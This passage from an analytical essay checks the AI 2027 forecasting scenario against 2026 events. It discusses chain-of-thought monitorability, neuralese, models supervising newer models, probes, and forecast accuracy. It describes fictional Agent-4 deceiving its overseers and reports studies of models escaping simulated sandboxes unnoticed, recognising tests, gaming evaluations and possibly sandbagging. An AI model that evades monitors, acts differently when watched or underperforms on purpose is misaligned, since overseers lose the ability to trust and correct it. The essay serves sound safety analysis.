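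The evidence of 2026 favors the scenario on the speed of early adoption. Revenue cannot grow twelvefold in a year unless customers find a product useful and can start using it quickly. But revenue is weak evidence that companies have reorganised around AI, since a company can pay for it and otherwise carry on as before. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion was also only about 0.1% of the world's economic output.

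The employment studies fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account somewhat better, because companies that had reorganised around AI would probably need fewer people, and total headcount has hardly moved. They are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which doesn't predict a large effect by this date either. OpenAI's flat revenue is even weaker evidence. Some readers took the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 as support for the normal technology view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, called this "strange", because one product should not change anyone's view of AI's long-term course. That reasoning also applies to GPT-6.2.

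### Mathematics, software and medicine

*AI 2027* covers little about sciences other than AI research until 2028, when new inventions and medicines start to arrive weekly. Results in mathematics came much sooner. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

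A proof like this is an invention in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Engineers who design aircraft already use approximate solutions to the equations and will probably keep using them in the same way. Even within mathematics, a solved problem may not be worth much by itself. Tao and colleagues (2026), a group of 25 Fields Medal winners, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

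The number of mathematicians who use AI is a better measure of its spread. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That is very fast adoption, although a contribution can range from the main idea to help with a routine calculation. AI can also spread unusually easily in mathematics, because a mathematician needs no laboratory or licence to try a model and can often check its answer.

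Sometimes the same ability has an immediate practical use. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. The libraries already had users, who can benefit from the proofs, and from any repairs made along the way, without changing how they work.

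Medicine is close to the opposite case. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each one afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. A model that could treat far more serious conditions would still have to go through similar stages, and a regulator would have good reason to make them longer.

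## How people could lose the ability to inspect AI models

The physicians in Utah's pilot can check an AI's prescriptions because they see each one and know what a good one looks like. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses both abilities with its own models during 2027. The models first stop reasoning in words that people can read, then become better at AI research than the people and older models that check their work.

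### From words to neuralese

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. The model can use what its layers computed for earlier tokens, but results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write out some of its reasoning. *AI 2027* compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes, which is slow but leaves a record that other people can read.

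A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries only log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits of information. A model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, each about that size. For example, 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each hold 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much as a token. Neuralese sends all these numbers back to the model's early layers, so the model can keep thinking without writing anything. Agent-3's long-term memory also changes from text notes to bundles of numbers.

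OpenBrain's researchers can ask Agent-3 to translate its thoughts into English, but they can trust the translation only if Agent-3 is honest, and whether it is honest is one of the things they are trying to find out.

Researchers at Meta published a version of neuralese in 2024. As far as Kokotajlo's team knew in April 2025, no leading company had used it in its best models, and they guessed that training cost too much. An ordinary model can learn from every word of "This is an example" at once, because the whole sentence is known in advance. With neuralese, the model has to finish processing "This" before it has the numbers it needs for "is", which leaves much of the chips' capacity unused. Companies could have added neuralese later in training, but the team thought the gains would be limited while later training was a small part of the total. They expected the trade-off to be much better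 by April 2027.

The scenario could also happen without neuralese. Models might learn to reason in an artificial language that is more compact than English and hard for people to interpret. Or companies might train models to write reasoning that looks good, which could teach them to communicate with each other in harmless-looking text.

Kokotajlo's team thought it possible that the first AIs to automate AI research would still reason in mostly faithful English, meaning that the words reflect how the model reached its answer. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenBrain's safety team might have read Agent-4's plans instead of inferring them from indirect signs.

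### Older models supervising newer ones

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to 200 of its staff in January 2027, and only ten of them work on alignment. After Agent-3 arrives in March, people need several days to check one day of its work, so they read only a small part of its output and leave most of the rest to weaker models, including Agent-2. These models can spot something obvious, such as code that would help Agent-3 escape. Agent-2 can also give Agent-3 the same task twice, worded differently and with its memory erased in between, and alert a person if the answers don't match.

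OpenBrain's plan comes from a 2023 proposal by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The company will align Agent-3 with existing methods, verify that this worked, and then have Agent-3 help align its successor. The verification is inconclusive, but OpenBrain goes ahead because most insiders think Agent-3 is fine. Agent-3 has learned to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is not always good, but it is not plotting against anyone.

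By September, Agent-3 is supervising Agent-4 but can't understand its neuralese, just as people can't understand Agent-3's. Agent-4 also knows exactly how to look good to its supervisor. Agent-3 tries to align Agent-4 but fails for much the same reasons as the human staff. It can't judge well enough whether the training has worked, and the people in charge are reluctant to give up performance for safety. AI supervisors let OpenBrain check far more work, but they don't help when they can't understand that work.

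### Honesty training and tests

Honesty training works only where graders can tell a true answer from a false one. If Agent-3 claims that a new training method halves the error rate, researchers can rerun the experiment, so over many rounds true reports earn more reward than false ones. Graders can't check answers about politics this way, so they reward whatever sounds right to them. Agent-3 learns to repeat the middle-of-the-road view of the press and educated elites, or the user's own view if it knows it.

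In AI 2027, it is unclear whether honesty training makes Agent-3 more honest, even in scientific work. Before the training, Agent-3 sometimes makes up data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but training penalises only the lies that graders catch, so the number of detected lies would fall whether the model lied less or lied more skilfully.

Tests of behaviour can't establish whether a model has reliably adopted the principles its developers wrote down. A model that does well on every test may be following them temporarily for some other purpose, or only trying to appear to follow them. It may also have adopted them sincerely, but in a way that will break down in situations unlike its training.

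The value of a safety test depends mostly on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety team thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or to behave well only when it recognises a test. An aligned model passes a given test 99% of the time, and the other kind passes 95% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to only 51%, and more tests add little if the model recognises them all. But if the other kind of model failed to recognise half the tests and misbehaved in those, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes would be strong evidence of alignment.

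OpenBrain tries to disguise its tests. In one, Agent-3 learns that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. But by April 2027 the models are clever enough to guess that such traps exist, even though the company has removed discussion of them from the training data. The safety team also trains some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods can fix them. The methods fail on the worst of these models, which act aligned during training and testing but behave very differently afterwards.

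### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could in principle reveal Agent-3's goals, but in the story it is too primitive. Agent-3 has trillions of parameters, and the safety team understands only a few of its parts, such as some of the circuits it uses to retrieve knowledge. The researchers also suspect that "true goals" is too simple an idea, but they have no better theory.

The team can also train probes, small detectors that learn from many examples what a model's internal activity looks like when it is plotting or writing sabotaged code. Probes help the team decide what to investigate, but their alarms are weak proof. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 99% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million episodes, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A probe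 may also respond the same way to a model that is planning a deception and one that is only thinking about deception. This is why OpenBrain's leaders can see the warnings about Agent-4 and still disagree about whether to stop using it.

### Reasoning without words in 2026

Researchers in the real world have also worried that models' reasoning could become unreadable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, described monitoring this reasoning as an imperfect but promising way to catch misbehaviour, and warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI tested how well models could control what they wrote in their reasoning. The models were bad at it, and OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

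OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models had to obey instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, obeyed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

Astra's design also came closer to neuralese than earlier designs had, though neuralese as *AI 2027* describes it has not appeared. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described part of the model as using a method called recurrent depth, or looping, in which the internal state passes through some layers more than once before the model writes a token. This allows extra steps of unwritten reasoning, but only a limited number per token, whereas full neuralese would let a model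 keep reasoning this way indefinitely. Looping also avoids the training inefficiency that Kokotajlo's team expected to delay neuralese, because the model can still learn from all the words of a sentence at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra uses only a little looping and that OpenAI considers its effect on monitoring minimal.

The larger change is in how much models can work out without writing anything. Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with problems from mathematics competitions, rated by how long they take a person. Without written reasoning, Astra had about a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same chance with problems that take about four minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s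 no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, also estimated that Astra's figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier in the year, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

Astra's normal time horizon is about 40 hours, which is about 80 times as long as the 30-minute figure for mathematics. The comparison is rough because the 40-hour figure is for software. Astra probably still has to write down its reasoning for most of the longest work it can do, which is the main reason monitoring that reasoning is still useful.

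### Why the written record is shrinking

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November by Wang and colleagues, studied what makes models harder to monitor. The researchers estimated this from how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They found that a model can do more without writing when pretraining makes it better at predicting text, and also after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over its written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models that predict text better do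 more unwritten reasoning, and called on every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses the ability to read its models' reasoning in a single month because it adopts a new design, neuralese. If Wang and colleagues are right, companies will lose this ability gradually as they make better models, even if none of them adopts neuralese.

Mowshowitz doubts that ordinary improvement explains all of the drop. He estimates that Astra's general ability should have given it an unwritten horizon of five to nine minutes, not 30. He suspects another cause, such as the looping or changes in the training data. He would prefer this, because a company can reverse a bad design choice but can hardly stop making its models more capable. If ability alone is responsible, he thinks monitoring written reasoning is unlikely to survive another year without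 active efforts to improve it.

The other route in *AI 2027*, training the written reasoning to look good, has already happened by accident. OpenAI tries not to grade models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but found that it had graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepted this conclusion. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

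Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about an answer without revealing why the model gave it. The experiment also doesn't show that the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

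### How well monitors still work

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes it as typical for one leading model to review another's actions and written reasoning. When OpenAI tested Astra, the older GPT-5.6 Sol monitored it, much as Agent-2 monitors Agent-3.

In those tests, Astra did a task and the monitor had to answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, the monitor usually did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. When it saw only the actions, the monitor did better on Astra, though OpenAI attributed part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

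In its December study, AISI tested monitors that had access only to models' actions. It told the models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run AI agents. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main results. The table shows them with two of AISI's earlier results for Astra.

| Test | Earlier models | Newer model |
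| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Obeyed an instruction about its written reasoning | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm | under 15% of attempts | 45% of attempts (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. With those runs included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI also used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So these figures show what the model can do when told to, in an easy setting, and not how often it would try. They are still a bad sign, because developers want monitoring to work on the models that do try.

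Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions do much better. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly commit sabotage, a specialised monitor of this kind caught almost every successful attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It inferred that the danger may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. Mowshowitz thinks this is too optimistic, because written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it.

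The last step in the story, where the supervisor can no longer follow the model it supervises, has not happened. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, but could generally understand it. Still, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), likewise wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing".

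### Models that recognise tests

Models have also begun to change their behavior when they are tested or monitored, which is what makes OpenBrain's tests so hard to interpret. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored. OpenAI's system card describes "metagaming", its word for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about the task. In some cases Astra acted on this reasoning in ways that made the test result less meaningful.

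OpenAI can count only the cases in which a model writes down that it recognises a test. If a model writes less of its reasoning, the count may fall even though the model recognises tests as often as before. OpenAI revised the section six days after publication to make this limitation more prominent. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

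This makes the good news about Astra harder to assess. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's key evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its reasoning, which has become a less reliable source. His objection applies less to results based on what Astra did. But OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test, which might involve no visibly suspicious action.

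None of this shows that Astra has hidden goals like Agent-4's. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told a model to misbehave or to avoid detection. Agent-4 does so on its own initiative, for purposes it hides from OpenBrain.

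## How well the scenarios have matched events

*AI 2027* does not introduce Agent-4 until September 2027, so nobody can check that part of the story yet. But its dated predictions start in mid-2025, and 20 of the 33 months between its publication and the end of 2027 have passed. The authors have graded the early predictions and use the grades to revise their forecasts.

### Measuring the pace

The forecasters write a detailed story, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, which they call the pace of progress, and adjust their dates to match. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long as predicted.

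For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two or three months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at a third to a half of the predicted pace. Lifland put the figure at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions in this way and put the overall pace at about 65%. The table shows some of the results.

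| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | keeps growing | probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The SWE-bench prediction was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the authors made it. Models gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Survey respondents predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

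The overall figure depends on how the group averages its results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The group reasonably prefers the first method because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute.

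The AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve it had published with the scenario. Readers in April 2025 saw only the mistaken curve, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of what the group told them, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The group had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Removing the SWE-bench result would raise the average, while removing the compute predictions, which were mostly on schedule, would lower it. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore can't be attributed only to faster AI progress.

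### The trouble with research uplift

The lowest grade in February was 17%, for how much AI was speeding up research on algorithms. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% average obscured the low grade by combining it with those for benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. As a hypothetical example, suppose the scenario predicted that AI's contribution to research speed would rise from 20% to 40% in a year, and they later concluded that it had risen from 5% to 23%. Measured from the original 20%, it rose by only 3 of the predicted 20 points, a pace of 15%, even though the actual increase was 18 points, or 90% of the prediction.

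Their explanation is reasonable, but the error still matters. They overestimated how useful AI already was in April 2025, and a scenario that starts too far ahead will reach its later milestones too early.

In November, METR's study of Anthropic led the forecasting group to reverse its earlier assessment and estimate that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The group used its forecasting model to roughly reproduce the scenario and find when it reaches the same speedup, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The scenario takes 24 months to reach that point, in April 2027, so getting there in 19 months is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

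The 17% and the 1.26 aren't directly equivalent, as one covers algorithms and the other covers AI progress as a whole. Even so, much of the jump must come from new estimates of something nobody can observe directly. Being five months ahead on this measure doesn't mean the rest of the scenario is ahead.

### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a forecast, the group stretches the scenario's timeline:

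new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) ÷ pace

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23.5 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would arrive just over 31 months after publication, in November 2027. The AI Futures Project reported mid-2027 for the same pace because, according to its footnote, it assumed that coding would be fully automated at the very start of 2027, after 21 months. Dividing 21 by 0.75 gives 28 months, or the beginning of August.

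| Pace | Counting from January 2027 | Counting from March 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The earlier starting point is defensible because the group was forecasting the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder in the story. But using it shifts the resulting date by three months or more. Within the group's range of 70% to 90%, the date can fall anywhere from March 2027 to January 2028.

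Stretching the timeline also lengthens the takeoff. In February, the group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations assume that a pace measured on indicators such as revenue and benchmark scores will still apply once AI does most of the research. If AI is harder to improve than the authors thought, or speeds up its own development more than they thought, the pace will change during that stage, when it matters most.

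Kokotajlo gave the method little weight. In August, it moved his forecast for the Automated Coder by one month.

### Coding agents, China and the public

The scenario was most clearly right about coding. In the scenario, agents take instructions and make substantial changes to code on their own in 2025, and the chapter for early 2026 is called "Coding Automation". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, it was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. The scenario was also right that general-purpose agents, advertised in mid-2025 as personal assistants, would struggle to find users.

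Some correct predictions deserve little credit. The scenario describes companies training models to follow a written set of principles without being able to confirm that the training worked. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that this was already true at publication and called it an easy prediction.

The scenario underestimated how close the competition between American companies would be. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but in February 2026 the group estimated that the leader was at most two months ahead. Its prediction that models in ordinary use would stop behaving as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024 is harder to grade. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, and the prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted.

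The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did worse. By August, the group had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring compute a top priority. It acknowledged that it had no experts on China but thought it would have heard about such moves. The story was much more accurate about the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which it put at six months and which was actually about seven.

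AI 2027 also overestimated how good AI companies' security would be. By this point in the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against insiders and the best criminal hackers. The AI Futures Project didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents, although their model weights might be better protected.

The forecasters called public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, their biggest error. They had predicted that it would rise, but the survey they chose showed no increase. They thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but people who work on AI all day are badly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it. In any case, public attention doesn't belong in an average used to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, because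 it doesn't make models improve faster.

### The record of the 2021 scenario

There has been more time to check Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, against events. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside review, found 35 predictions in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and judged more than half completely correct.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
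| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The review lists totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns because of an addition error.) Accuracy fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, which is expected because each year's forecast builds on guesses about the year before. The grades are rough because the reviewer spent only about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland.

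The reviewer was most impressed by three of Kokotajlo's predictions about money and compute: that by 2023 the largest models would earn back their training costs within about a year, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that the largest training run that year would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo also expected models to write notes to themselves before answering, now called chain of thought, and to work together in "bureaucracies", much like today's groups of agents. In his story, AI assistants become useful in 2026, as they have. He told Collier (2026) in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

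Sometimes he was right about the result but wrong about how it would happen. He expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, though its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. American restrictions on chip exports to China also came in 2022, rather than in 2024 as he had predicted.

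His worst predictions were about society. In the story, AI propaganda becomes so effective that by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, each with its own censorship, and Mormons have built a Christian version with its own email and social network. None of this happened, although Kokotajlo told Collier he was still unsure how much bots influence public opinion. He also predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, seven factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

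He underestimated how many people would use AI, expecting hundreds of millions to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. Collier suggested that he also underestimates how long physical projects take. He agreed about chip factories but pointed out that he had correctly predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive quickly.

Both scenarios have been more accurate about technology and business than about governments and the public. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the later chapters of *AI 2027*, where the plot depends increasingly on what the US and Chinese governments do.

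The 2021 record is still impressive, but it is a single case. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year that did better. The challenge is fair, but it is hard to separate skill from luck without a collection of such scenarios. He also told Collier that *AI 2027* should be harder to get right because it covers more technological change, including new model designs and the intelligence explosion, though over a shorter period.

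### Grades by outsiders

The forecasters have an interest in giving themselves good grades. They limited this problem by publishing their numerical predictions in advance and their grades in a public spreadsheet. On research uplift, they chose the harsher of two possible calculations.

The few outside reviews don't suggest that the authors graded their own forecasts too generously. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from early October 2025, concluded that events were about a month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025. A month's delay after six months would mean that events were moving at about 83% of the predicted pace, well above the authors' estimate of 65%, though the review covered a shorter period.

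FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines research, was less convinced. According to Longterm Wiki, it found that companies seemed to be prioritizing commercial success over the race to AGI, and that most were not devoting resources to using AI internally to get there faster. It also thought Anthropic's safety policy made the company unlikely to drive an unchecked takeoff. METR's later study casts doubt on the claim about internal use, at least for Anthropic.

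*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of Aschenbrenner's essay, judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are only weak evidence that a scenario will be right about 2027. Second Thoughts pointed out that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress make similar predictions until AI is close to human ability at most things. Both groups expected better coding agents and higher revenue. Lifland replied that some evidence should distinguish the two views before then, but agreed that it would need careful interpretation. The best such evidence is probably AI's effect on the speed of research, but grades on that measure have been the least stable.

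Nobody has a good way to grade the predictions about alignment either. A company may report that its model is aligned, as OpenBrain does in the story, and observers can't tell whether this is true until something goes wrong.

### How the authors' dates have moved

Except in the last row, the table gives the date by which each forecaster thought a milestone was as likely as not to have arrived. Only rows for the same milestone are directly comparable.

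| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | end of 2030 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
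| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

During 2025 the forecast dates moved later. Lifland's change was larger than it looks, because the Automated Coder is the easier of the two coding milestones. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, after METR reported faster growth in time horizons and coding agents became much more popular. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research even sooner.

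The largest and fastest change came with the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave median arrival dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project made that condition explicit only in August 2026. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for things like government intervention, but some authors had assumed there would be none. The older dates in the table may therefore rest on different assumptions. The condition also makes the new forecast harder to test. If the leading companies agree to pause in early 2027, as the group's November post urges, the absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end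 of that year won't show that the forecast was wrong.

Changing dates in both directions is not a fault in itself. Forecasters who can predict that their date will move later should move it now, so a good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict. The forecasts also have wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from 2027 to 2070, and with that much uncertainty, new evidence can easily move a median by a year or two.

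The shift at the end of 2025 came mostly from correcting the group's own model, which suggests that the original dates had a weak basis. The changes in 2026 came mostly from new measurements, which looks more like learning. But the corrected model also predicted the November measurement poorly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had assigned less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, the result would favour a model that had assigned a 40% chance over the corrected model by more than ten to one.

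Lifland's changing estimates show how unsettled the forecasts are. In April 2025, the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August 2026, he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. Less than three months later, he expected AI to pass a harder milestone in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

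## How scenarios compare with surveys, prediction markets and models

Kokotajlo's group now expects AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. Forecasters who use other methods give dates for roughly human-level AI from 2027 to about 2050. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but a lot of it comes from differences in the questions and in the people who answer them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

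The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how analysts turn the answers into a date. Each person gives three years and a probability for each, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 15%. The average is 45% but the middle answer is 30%, so an analyst who averages will probably report an earlier date than one who takes the middle answer.

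The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The two surveys were very similar, so a difference in wording probably doesn't explain the change. But Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the exact year deserves little weight.

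The researchers' record is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones and judged them about right overall. Predictions about mathematics were much worse. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months later. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. It also found some sign that people put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, and the researchers' 2023 answer of 24 years falls within that range.

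Some newer surveys focus more on attitudes. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers the hopes and worries of more than 4,000 researchers. In another survey, reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Other professions can give very different dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems like AGI within a few years.

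### Expert panels and tournaments

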